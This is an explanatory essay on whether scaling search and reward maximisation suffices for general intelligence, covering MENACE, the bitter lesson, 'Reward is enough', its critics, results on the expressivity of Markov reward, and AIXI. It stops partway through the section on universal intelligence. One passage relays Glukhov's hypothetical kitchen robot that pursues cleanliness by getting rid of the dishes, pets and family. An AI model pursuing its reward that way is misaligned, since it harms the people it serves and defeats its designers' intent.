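# Is Scaling Search and Optimisation Against a Fixed Objective Enough for General Intelligence?

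## The claim and its parts

Researchers in artificial intelligence have long disagreed about how much of a mind has to be designed. Some propose giving a system an objective, meaning a quantity to raise or lower, such as games won or prediction error, along with a signal that carries information about what counts as improvement, and then letting it learn or search. With enough computing power and a rich enough environment, they expect behaviour of any complexity to follow, including general intelligence. Critics expect such a system to stall unless its designers add something, perhaps a model of the world, a lasting memory, or a way of exploring that no single objective supplies. The two camps often mean different things by "enough".

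### A learner made of matchboxes

A very small machine can carry out the whole recipe. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Donald Michie, 1963) describes MENACE, a device built from matchboxes and coloured beads, which learned to play noughts and crosses. MENACE always moved first, and each of its 287 boxes stood for one position it could face, with rotations and mirror images counted as the same position. The beads in a box stood for the available moves, one colour per square. To make a move, the operator shook and tilted the matching box, and the colour of the first bead to reach the front determined the square.

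MENACE learned after each game. If it had won, the operator put three extra beads of the chosen colour into every box used in that game. After a draw, the operator added one extra bead to each box. After a loss, the operator took away the bead that had been drawn from each box.

Symmetry leaves only three different first moves (corner, edge and centre). The opening box held four beads for each, so MENACE began by playing the centre with probability 4/12, or 33%. One win from the centre raised that to 7/15, or 47%, while one loss would have cut it to 3/11, or 27%. Boxes for later moves held fewer beads of each colour, down to one at the machine's fourth move. With three squares open at that point, a win raised the chosen move's probability from 1/3 to 4/6, and a loss removed the move permanently. Michie wanted results to change the probabilities of later moves more, because those moves are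 more likely than early ones to be responsible for the result.

The standard vocabulary maps onto the matchboxes as follows.

| Term | Meaning | In MENACE |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The quantity that training is meant to raise or lower | Good results, with a win above a draw and a draw above a loss |
| Reward | A single number that the agent receives at each step and whose total it should maximise | +3, +1 or −1 when the game ends, and nothing before |
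| Improvement signal | The information that determines how the learner changes | The beads added or removed, box by box |
| Agent | The part that receives observations and chooses actions | The boxes and their beads |
| Policy | The rule by which the agent chooses | The mix of colours in each box |
| Environment | Everything outside the agent that responds to its actions | The rules of the game and the human opponent |
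| Search | Trying many candidates and keeping those that score best | The random draws of beads, repeated over many games |

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to obtain more reward, as MENACE did. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) count only the decision-maker as the agent, so even a robot's own body is part of its environment.

A later change of Michie's shows the difference between an objective and an improvement signal, which are easy to confuse. He simulated the boxes on a Pegasus 2 computer, then modified the program to judge each result against the average of past results. A draw now strengthened a player's moves if the player usually lost and weakened them if the player usually won. This changed the signal but not the objective, since the ranking of win, draw and loss stayed the same.

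### Fixed, open-ended and general

An objective is *fixed* if somebody sets it before training starts and it does not change in response to what the system discovers. MENACE's objective was fixed in this sense. The objective of a program that learns by playing against copies of itself (self-play) is also fixed, because the definition of winning stays the same even as the opponent gets harder to beat.

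*Open-ended* describes a process that keeps producing things both new and learnable, with no fixed end point. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make this precise with the help of an observer who watches a system's products arrive one after another and tries to predict the next ones. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error on product number $T$ after having seen the first $t$. The system shows novelty if, whatever the observer has seen so far, something harder to predict is always still to come:

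$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the history always lowers the expected loss, so that $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$ whenever $t<t'<T$. Both conditions are needed. A television showing pure static fails the first, since an observer who has learned the statistics of static has nothing left to learn. A television that jumps at random between unrelated channels fails the second, because the old channels don't help predict the next.

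On this definition, a system with a fixed objective can be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which trained only to win at Go and kept finding strategies that were new to expert players and that they could learn from. MENACE would qualify only briefly, because noughts and crosses soon has no new strategies left to find. Most present systems fall somewhere in between, so *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) treats open-endedness as a matter of degree, running from static models through language models with added memory to fully open-ended agents.

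*General competence* is the ability to achieve many different goals in many different settings, including unfamiliar ones. This is close to the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence, often quoted in writing on reinforcement learning, as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". MENACE had no general competence. It could not even play noughts and crosses as the second player, because it had no boxes for those positions. AlphaGo was a vastly stronger player, but its general competence was hardly greater.

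### Three readings of "enough"

When somebody says that an objective, a signal and a learner are enough for general intelligence, the claim may be any of these:

1. **In principle.** Behaviour that is best for some objective in a rich environment would show general competence.
2. **In practice.** Learners that people can build and afford would find such behaviour.
3. **Without additions.** Nobody would have to design any further part by hand.

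The first reading describes the best behaviour but not how to find it, so one can accept it and still doubt the second. Even in noughts and crosses, where perfect play fits on a sheet of paper, a learner can fail to find it. When Michie's simulated learner trained against an opponent that moved at random, neither of two runs ended in infallible play. Michie attributed this to reinforcements that were too strong, so that the program "jumped to premature conclusions" and never fully unlearned them.

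The gap is much wider in larger games. Backgammon has about 10<sup>20</sup> positions. A learner with one box for each, playing a game a second and meeting a hundred new positions in every game, would need about thirty billion years to see them all once, even though a best policy exists. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s learned to play as well as the strongest humans because it replaced the boxes with a neural network, which applied what it had learned in one position to others like it. Tesauro changed the agent but kept the objective, which was to win. The second reading depends on what changes of that kind can achieve.

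Silver and colleagues distinguish these two readings. They offer a hypothesis about which abilities reward-maximising behaviour would contain, and separately conjecture that powerful learners would acquire those abilities in practice. They give no guarantee about how much experience the learners would need.

One can also accept the second reading and reject the third. MENACE learned from wins and losses, but Michie had listed the positions for it, merged the symmetrical ones, and decided how many beads each stage of the game should have. An engineer who wants a working system may not mind such help, but anyone defending the third reading has to count it as an added part. This is hard to do consistently because every learner has some structure that somebody chose. It is unclear, for example, whether Tesauro's network was an added part or simply the learner, and some of the dispute over the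 third reading is about where to draw that line. The answer matters most when the added structure is specific to one task, like a table of noughts-and-crosses positions, rather than a general-purpose network that can be used for speech as well as backgammon.

### Raw power and the bitter lesson

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early argument for putting computing power first in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). If the human nervous system has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or silent and able to switch once a millisecond, it can change 40 trillion bits per second. A PDP-10, the typical computer of a major AI laboratory, could change about ten million at most. Moravec put the difference at a factor of a million and thought it explained much of the field's disappointing progress. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years and seemed about to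 fall faster, so he expected a million dollars to buy human-equivalent power in about ten years.

Moravec compared this to flight. Without enough power for its weight, an aeroplane is heartbreaking to build; with enough, even crude machines get off the ground, and their builders can refine them by experiment. He also described evolution and culture in terms close to the recipe, as processes that try many possibilities, select the best and combine the successes. But he saw that unaided search becomes impractical, because the number of possible assemblies grows exponentially with the number of components. His remedy was to build in stages, as evolution went from cells to organs to animals. Thirty yes-or-no design choices give about a billion candidates if made all at once, but only 6 × 32 = 192 if made in six stages of five. This reduction depends on being able to tell a good part from a bad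 one before the whole exists, and a single verdict at the end doesn't provide that information.

Moravec called power "an essential ingredient" that others had left out, but he did not claim it was sufficient. He still expected progress to need "incremental improvements and occasional insights into sub-problems". He also later pushed back his date for the necessary hardware. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted it for the 2020s, though now in cheap machines instead of million-dollar ones.

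*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a set of notes dated the same month as the essay, objects to the whole approach. The notes are unsigned but filed under the initials JMC, which are John McCarthy's. The writer saw "no guarantee" that the ideas then current would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and merely impractical, which the writer called "simply false". The writer also suggested that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. The two men therefore disagreed about whether AI was short of computing power or ideas, though the writer conceded that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

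By 2019 the field had four more decades of results to argue from. Rich Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, draws on four areas:

- In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game.
- In Go the same thing happened twenty years later, with learning by self-play added to search.
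- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s, and deep learning later went further in the same direction.
- In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

Sutton finds the same pattern in all four. Researchers build in what they know, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning. He attributes this to the falling price of computation, which makes any method tuned to today's machines likely to fall behind in only slightly more time than a typical research project takes.

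Sutton's essay does not assert all three readings of "enough", though it is often cited as if it did. Its central claim is that general methods that exploit computation beat methods that exploit human knowledge. A method can win every such comparison and still fall short of general competence. Sutton also does not discuss what the search should aim at. In his four cases the aim was easy to specify, because a game has a winner and a transcript or an image label is right or wrong. The record of those fields is therefore weak evidence about tasks where nobody can supply such a measure. He comes closest to the third reading when he says we should "build in only the meta-methods" that can find and capture the world's complexity. That rules out hand-coding ideas about space, objects or other agents, but it leaves people to design the meta-methods. Sutton also notes, without objecting, that modern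 vision networks keep convolution (the use of the same filter at every place in an image) and certain invariances.

### Three hypotheses that sound alike

Three further claims circulate under similar names, and evidence for one regularly turns up in arguments about another.

The *reward hypothesis*, also Sutton's, holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be treated as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions on preferences under which this is true. The hypothesis is about expressing goals, so it could be true even if no machine could achieve any of them.

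Silver and colleagues' *reward-is-enough* hypothesis holds that perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of a single reward in a complex environment. They warn in a footnote against confusing this with the reward hypothesis. The reward hypothesis requires a suitable reward for every goal, whereas reward-is-enough requires only one reward, even a modest one, whose maximisation calls for all these abilities.

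The *scaling hypothesis* is a claim about learners. In the version Gwern Branwen set out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), intelligence comes from simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at very large scale, and more sophisticated behaviour emerges as the networks grow. The hypothesis concerns what works in practice, and it need not involve reward. Its main evidence was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict text. Silver and colleagues argue that prediction alone cannot be enough, because it provides no principle for choosing actions.

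Bowling and colleagues point out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as McCarthy defines it, and every goal is a reward to maximise, as the reward hypothesis holds, then anyone who solves reinforcement learning has built AI. The inference is sound, but "solves" has to cover every goal and every environment, and neither premise provides a method for doing that.

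## The argument from one reward to every ability

Silver and colleagues argue that a single goal is enough to produce general intelligence, provided that an agent pursues it well in a complex enough environment. Their main example is a squirrel whose only goal is to minimise hunger over time. The squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to bury them and find them again later. It also has to mislead other squirrels about where its stores are, or they will steal them. Minimising hunger therefore requires vision, memory and deception, even though the squirrel has no separate goal for any of them.

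The other example is an agent that receives a reward of +1 for every round pebble it collects. It must first recognise pebbles and pick them up. A better collector would also understand how tides move pebbles, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and quarry and shape new pebbles, and a very good one might set up a company to collect them.

Silver and colleagues do not number their steps, but the reasoning goes roughly like this:

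1. Behaviour that maximises reward in an environment includes every ability that high reward there requires.
2. In an environment as complex as the natural world, high reward requires perception, knowledge, planning, memory, language and social intelligence, and this holds for many different simple rewards.
3. Such an environment also keeps changing the agent's circumstances, so high reward requires achieving a great variety of subgoals flexibly, which is what general intelligence consists in.
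4. So behaviour that maximises one simple reward in such an environment shows general intelligence.
5. Powerful agents that learn by trial and error will, in practice, acquire such behaviour when they live in such an environment.
6. So powerful reinforcement learning agents could amount to artificial general intelligence.

Steps 1 to 4 are the reward-is-enough hypothesis, and step 5 is the separate conjecture about learning. Silver and colleagues claim that an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would learn grammar because grammar helps it collect them, even though it isn't rewarded for grammar itself. The hypothesis would be much weaker if it allowed rewards tailored to each behaviour, since one can devise such a reward for almost any behaviour, such as a point for every grammatical sentence.

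The conjecture is riskier, and it doesn't guarantee sample efficiency, the ability to learn from little experience. Silver and colleagues expect the speed of learning to depend on the environment, the algorithm and the learner's built-in biases, and they grant that environments can be designed in which learning fails. Their evidence is a few systems such as AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned several board games from wins and losses. They concede that these systems' environments are far narrower than an animal's.

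### Why reward, and why almost any reward

Silver and colleagues compare reward maximisation with other principles that might account for every ability. Prediction alone does not give an agent a reason to act. Someone who can forecast the tides perfectly still needs a goal to decide whether to go to the beach. Silver and colleagues accept that imitating people might reproduce every human ability, given enough data. They do not accept that it would produce an agent able to pursue non-human goals in non-human surroundings, or to find solutions that no human has shown it. They have a similar worry about learning from any fixed record of past behaviour. A large record of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester, and an agent that cannot try things out cannot discover which gaps in its knowledge matter. They treat evolution as an instance of their own view, with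 reproductive success as the reward and mutation and crossover as one method of maximising it, though engineers may prefer other rewards and methods.

These arguments consider each principle alone, so they don't apply to a system that first learns to predict human text and then learns from reward, which is how developers now build the leading language models. Silver and Sutton still hold their view. The blog essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) summarises their later manifesto, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, as arguing that a system that only reproduces human knowledge cannot reliably discover what lies beyond it, so agents should learn from a continuing stream of their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and his co-founder Khurram Javed also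 argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations.

Silver and colleagues expect the choice of reward to matter little. A squirrel that maximised its lifespan, its offspring or its freedom from pain would still need to see, climb and handle things, because the trees and the weather are the same whatever it wants. This is plausible for those rewards, but not for all rewards. If an agent receives +1 at every step no matter what it does, it needs no ability to maximise its reward. A squirrel with a permanently full feeder can keep its hunger near zero by sitting next to it. The pebble reward generates so much activity because it has no upper limit, so a slightly cleverer collector can always get more reward. Silver and colleagues write only that intelligence "may be quite robust" to the choice, which leaves room for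 exceptions, but these examples suggest that their argument also requires extra ability to keep bringing more reward, which they don't state.

### Is the hypothesis true by definition?

Herbert Roitblat thought the argument was circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then propose that maximising reward produces intelligence. In *Building artificial intelligence*, an essay on the technology website TechTalks, Roitblat compared this to the candidate in Molière's play who explains that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

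He is right about step 1. If catching prey requires seeing it, then the best hunter must be able to see, and no experiment could show otherwise. But step 2 is a claim about what particular environments require, which can be false. It is false of noughts and crosses, where perfect play requires neither language nor knowledge of other minds. It could also be false of much more complex environments, if a simple, unintelligent strategy earned as much reward there as intelligence did.

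Some organisms seem to do well in a rich environment without sophisticated abilities. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, points out that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass. Grass shares a meadow with squirrels and reproduces very well without planning. Silver and colleagues can answer this objection because they count an agent's body as part of its environment. By that definition, grass with its roots and squirrels with their paws live in different environments, and only the squirrel's rewards planning. This saves the premise, but it also means that a "rich environment" includes a body capable of exploiting the richness, and somebody has to provide that body for an artificial agent.

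Roitblat also doubts that every ability exists for the sake of a reward. He borrows an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who pointed out that the decorated triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice look purposeful but are a by-product of putting a dome on arches. Some human abilities may likewise be by-products. This possibility weakens the hypothesis as an account of where natural intelligence came from. It matters less to an engineer, who wants to know whether maximising a reward would produce the abilities, even if some of them arose as by-products.

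### What the reward does not supply

Roitblat writes that reward "can only select from the raw material that is available." A mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly and navigate by sonar. He thinks psychologists and programmers regularly overlook how much they have put in beforehand. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner and others trained pigeons to peck at a lit disc for grain. Researchers found only many years later that pigeons in a dark box peck at a lit disc without any reward, so the animals already tended to do what the experimenters wanted. AlphaZero's designers likewise supplied the rules, turn-taking, a method for searching a tree of moves, and a network that converts a board position into move probabilities. Roitblat argues that a general intelligence would have to come up with its own way of representing a problem.

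How much this limits an agent depends on its basic actions. An agent with ten possible commands can form 10<sup>20</sup> different sequences of twenty commands, so if the commands are small enough (a muscle twitch, a letter of the alphabet), almost any behaviour corresponds to some sequence. The difficulty is then finding that sequence, which is a problem for the conjecture about learning and not for the hypothesis. But if the designer has fixed a representation that can't express some behaviour, Roitblat's point holds without qualification.

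Silver and colleagues accept that an agent may need some knowledge before it has any experience to learn from. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn anything about lions. In artificial agents, they say, such knowledge comes "by design". They expect it to make up a smaller share of what an agent knows in richer and longer-lived environments, where an agent might need to know more than anybody could build in. That is reasonable, but by accepting that some knowledge may have to be built in, they concede something to those who say that the recipe needs additions.

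Silver and colleagues also answer the complaint that the environment alone produces these abilities. They write that friends, teachers, tools and libraries shape which abilities a person acquires, but that people acquire sophisticated abilities in every culture, so intelligence of some kind doesn't depend on the details. This comparison covers only a narrow range of environments, because every human culture contains language and other people. Slides for a McGill University lecture on Silver and colleagues' paper include the environment's role in an alternative title, "Interaction + Goals are enough", and add that most environments in reinforcement learning research are definitely not rich enough.

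Glukhov's main objection concerns another example in "Reward is enough", a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness and is expected to learn to recognise dirty dishes, predict mess from conversation and encourage children to be tidier. Glukhov replies that the robot might instead get rid of the dishes, the pets and the family, and that only a person outside the system can supply the rules that prevent this. The objection does not undermine the hypothesis, because a robot able to do all that would have plenty of ability, but it does count against assuming that a simple reward will produce the behaviour its designer intended.

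Glukhov's point about learning is more fundamental. An agent that learns the value of an activity from reward has to try it many times, but people found few companies in a lifetime, so they rely on habits, norms and rules of thumb instead. He also sees the whole programme as a return to behaviourism, which tried to explain conduct by its history of reinforcement. Silver and colleagues had anticipated this and answered that reinforcement learning, unlike behaviourism, lets an agent construct and use an internal state. Glukhov denies that even Skinner's radical behaviourism ruled out internal states. He may be right, but the practical difference is large, because an agent with an internal model can reject a bad business plan without trying it.

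### One number for several goals

The argument so far assumes that a single number can represent an agent's goals. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept most of the framework but argue that the reward should be a vector, a list with a separate number for each objective. An animal has to eat, drink, avoid pain and find mates, and a self-driving car has to balance travel time, energy and harm. Silver and colleagues said that one reward can represent weighted combinations of such objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums cannot reach some reasonable compromises.

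Suppose, for example, that a cleaning robot has three ways of working. The first scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 and 4. If cleanliness has weight *w* and quiet has weight 1 − *w*, the compromise always scores 4, while the better of the two extremes scores at least 5. So no weights will select the compromise, although a householder who dislikes both dirt and noise might well prefer it. This limit comes from adding up weighted scores. The designer could instead set the robot's reward at the end of the day to the lower of its two scores, which is still one number and would select the compromise.

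Vamplew and colleagues' other arguments are harder to answer. Some goals have a strict order of priority, such as safety first and speed only as a tie-breaker, and no single number can represent that order when the quantities vary continuously. A user's priorities may also change. An agent that sees its objectives separately can learn about all of them at once and switch when this happens. If it has only seen the total, it lacks the information it needs to switch.

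They also find many drives in biology. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Dopamine, which looks like a candidate for the brain's single reward, behaves like an error signal rather than the reward itself, because it responds to rewards that are better than expected. In the philosophy talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in us. The squirrel example assumes an answer to that question.

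Having many drives doesn't rule out a single reward, though. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), which is otherwise critical of single rewards, grants that a fixed function can combine several drives into one number, and that priorities can shift with context if the agent's state includes the context. For example, an animal can value water more when it is thirsty because thirst is part of its state. The paper argues that the difficulty arises when a drive sets a minimum to meet rather than a quantity to increase. Even then, a single reward can sometimes work, such as 1 for meeting every minimum and 0 otherwise. Minimums on an average are a harder case, for reasons given below.

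Evolution seems to have produced several internal rewards from a single external one, and Vamplew and colleagues allow that an artificial agent might develop them too. Taste, for example, rewards an animal immediately for eating nutrients that improve its chances of having offspring only much later. A forum essay, also titled *Reward Is Not Enough*, shows why separate internal signals can be useful. Suppose a designer rewards a young bird according to how good its singing sounds. This one reward is a poor way to train both the bird's singing and how it divides its time between practising and foraging, because a beginner that gets little reward for its songs may learn to stop practising.

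Vamplew and colleagues conclude that designers should build in several rewards, because this is more practical than waiting for an agent to develop them itself. They agree that a single reward is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation. In a shorter version, *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2023), they argue that even if a single reward were enough for general intelligence, it would not be enough to make such a system safe.

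### A task that no reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a reward can convey. In their set-up, Alice knows what she wants, Bob maximises reward, and Alice can communicate with Bob only by choosing the reward. Her task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. The reward must be *Markov*, meaning that it can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

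Their key counterexample has two states and two actions. The acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state, as in the logical "exclusive or". Suppose a robot walks through a hall and then a kitchen. In each room it can leave the lamp on or off, and Alice wants exactly one lamp on. Let the reward in the hall be *p* for on and *q* for off, and the reward in the kitchen be *u* for on and *v* for off. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount γ, which is between 0 and 1.

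| Hall | Kitchen | Total reward | Acceptable to Alice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | *p* + γ*v* | Yes |
| Off | On | *q* + γ*u* | Yes |
| On | On | *p* + γ*u* | No |
| Off | Off | *q* + γ*v* | No |

Alice needs each acceptable total to be higher than each unacceptable one, which would make the sum of the two acceptable totals higher than the sum of the two unacceptable ones. But both sums equal *p* + *q* + γ(*u* + *v*), so no choice of *p*, *q*, *u* and *v* works.

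If Alice only requires that both acceptable policies be optimal, the other two become optimal as well. "On, off" does at least as well as "on, on" only if *v* is at least *u*, and "off, on" does at least as well as "off, off" only if *u* is at least *v*. So *u* equals *v*, and since the two acceptable policies must also earn the same total, *p* equals *q*. All four policies then earn the same total. Letting the robot walk back and forth forever doesn't change this, because it multiplies every total by the same factor, 1/(1 − γ²).

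Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Nearly every kind of environment they tried had some sets that no Markov reward could express, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found tasks that a reward can express in each of several environments, but that no single reward can express in all of them. One reward may therefore not be enough to specify a task for an agent that moves between environments.

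The paper also gives Alice an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists and reports failure when none does. To use it, however, she must first specify in detail the behaviour she wants. In one experiment, the team chose two very cautious policies for crossing a small grid with a fire in it, then used the algorithm to derive a reward from them. A standard learning program trained on this reward quickly found one of the two policies. With the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, its behaviour never quite matched either. The designed reward worked well because it already encoded the desired behaviour. Silver and colleagues exclude this kind of reward when they say that abilities should arise implicitly.

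Alice can solve her problem with the lamps by letting the state include what the robot did in the hall. She can then give a reward of 1 in the kitchen for the opposite choice and 0 for the same choice. Both acceptable routes then have a return of γ, and the others have a return of 0. The task was inexpressible only because the reward could not depend on the robot's earlier choice.

### When one number is enough

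Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and the fifth is new. The paper comes with a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

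| Axiom | In plain words | Goals that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | Goals with values that resist comparison, as some philosophers think of justice and mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Goals whose preferences run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, does not change which is better | Goals with a limit on some average |
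| Continuity | If B lies between A and C in value, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Goals with absolute priorities, and goals with a limit on some average |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same experience in front of two prospects multiplies the strength of preference between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 | Goals that depend on the past, such as "exactly one lamp", and some goals that penalise risk |

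Independence requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest average earnings, provided its average safety margin doesn't fall below zero. Plan A earns 1 with a margin of 0. Plan B earns 3 with a margin of −1, which the company forbids, so it prefers A. Plan C earns nothing and has a margin of +1. A coin toss between A and C earns 0.5 on average with an average margin of 0.5. A coin toss between B and C earns 1.5 on average with an average margin of 0, which the company allows. It therefore prefers the toss that includes B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. Such violations are why a single reward can't always capture a minimum on an average.

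Continuity fails for a passenger who puts safety above everything. For this passenger, arriving safely and fast is best, arriving safely but slowly is second, and a crash is worst. Because even the smallest chance of a crash is worse than arriving slowly, no gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the slow journey. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) show in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that without continuity, a list of rewards in order of priority takes the place of the single reward, and a lower one matters only if the higher ones tie. They find that optimal policies for such lists keep many of the convenient properties of optimal policies for a single reward, while optimal policies under limits on averages do not.

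The fifth axiom is the one that the lamps violate. Write *u* for how good a history is, and *t* · A for the experience *t* followed by A. The axiom then says

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\bigl[u(A)-u(B)\bigr],\qquad 0\le\gamma(t)\le 1.$$

An earlier experience can weaken a later preference but can't reverse it. Alice's preferences do reverse. If the hall lamp is on, she wants the kitchen lamp off, and if the hall lamp is off, she wants the kitchen lamp on.

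Risk aversion can also make the best choice depend on what happened before. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first result always gives a total of 1. If the goal subtracts more than 2 points per unit of variance, the steady total is better. Here too, the remedy is to include the earlier result in the state.

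A single numerical reward can express any goal that satisfies the four classical axioms, if the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward at each step is the amount by which the latest experience improved the history so far. Bowling and colleagues warn that this may require a complete memory of the past, which no limited agent or observer has. So for goals like Alice's, the disagreement about single rewards is about whether the agent or the observer can remember enough of the past.

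Decades of psychological experiments have shown that people break the classical axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal differs from the behaviour of somebody pursuing it, and that a person can pursue a coherent goal badly. This answers part of Glukhov's case, which relied on criminals and entrepreneurs who would earn more doing something else, but it doesn't show that people have coherent goals.

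Researchers have since treated Markov reward as one of several languages for goals. Abel and Ho (2026) compare about a dozen in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. They list goals with limits, goals with strict priorities, goals that ask only for a good enough result, and goals written in temporal logic as more expressive than Markov reward. They suggest that Markov reward owes a lot of its standard status to convenience, because a reward that ignores history makes it easy to compute the value of a policy step by step.

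### What remains of the claim in principle

These theorems are a bigger problem for the reward hypothesis than for Silver and colleagues' reward-is-enough hypothesis. If rewards must be Markov, the reward hypothesis fails if even one goal breaks an axiom. Such a goal does not refute reward-is-enough, because a goal that no Markov reward can express may still arise as a subgoal. Suppose a householder gives the pebble collector one pebble whenever exactly one lamp is on. The agent's reward is still a count of pebbles, but to earn it the agent has to remember what it did in the hall.

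The harder problem is the move in step 3 from goals to subgoals. General competence covers many goals, but an agent with one reward pursues other goals only as far as they serve that reward. On an empty beach, the best pebble collector might be an expert geologist and know nothing about music. Among people who give pebbles in exchange for concerts, it would have a reason to learn the violin. If people will trade pebbles for anything they want, almost any human goal can become a subgoal of collecting pebbles. The agent's broad competence therefore comes from the range of things its environment rewards, which in this example are other people's goals.

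If the reward has no upper limit and the environment keeps rewarding new abilities, then in principle the best behaviour would show wide competence. Silver and colleagues support this claim with examples rather than a proof, and they give no test for whether a particular environment demands a wide enough range of abilities. The claim also leaves open how an agent could find such behaviour, even with unlimited time to search.

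## What unlimited search would achieve in theory

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) points out that unlimited computation would not solve AI by itself. It would make perfect chess trivial, because the rules define exactly what to search, but not driving a car, because nobody has defined that task exactly. Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, has unlimited time to search and is meant to supply the missing definition. It assumes only that some computer program could produce its environment.

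### An agent that weighs every program

In step *k*, AIXI takes an action *a<sub>k</sub>* and then receives an observation *o<sub>k</sub>* and a reward *r<sub>k</sub>*. It counts rewards up to a final step *m*, and chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\bigl[r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr]\sum_{q:\,q(a_{1:m})=o_{1:m}r_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

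- *q* is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. Each such program is one candidate environment.
- The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, followed by the possible future under consideration.
- 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup> is the program's weight, where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simpler environments count for more.
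- The square brackets contain the total reward from now until step *m*.
- The alternating sums and maxima are the search. Each sum averages over what the environment might do next, and each maximum picks the agent's best action at that point.

Suppose AIXI can press one of two buttons at each step, and only two programs fit its history. Button A gives a reward of 1 in both programs. Button B gives 0 in the first, which is 10 bits long, and 5 in the second, which is 13 bits long. The shorter program gets eight times the weight, so the probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. With one step left, AIXI presses A, because A's expected reward is 1 and B's is only 5/9. With ten steps left, pressing A every time gives a total of 10. Pressing B first shows which program is right, and AIXI can then press the better button for the remaining nine steps. The total is 50 with probability 1/9 and 9 with probability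 8/9, which averages about 13.6, so AIXI presses B. It explores because exploring raises its expected reward, so it needs no separate bonus for curiosity.

The designer still has to choose *m*, and Hutter shows that an infinite *m* can be a bad choice. Suppose a worker earns 100 days of holiday by working 10 days in a row, 400 by working 20, and so on. If the worker has 110 days to live, the best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100. If the worker lives forever, another day of work always earns a longer holiday, so the worker never stops and never gets any reward.

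### A measure that AIXI maximises by construction

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the same ideas into a score for any agent. They take intelligence to be general competence, and write it as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

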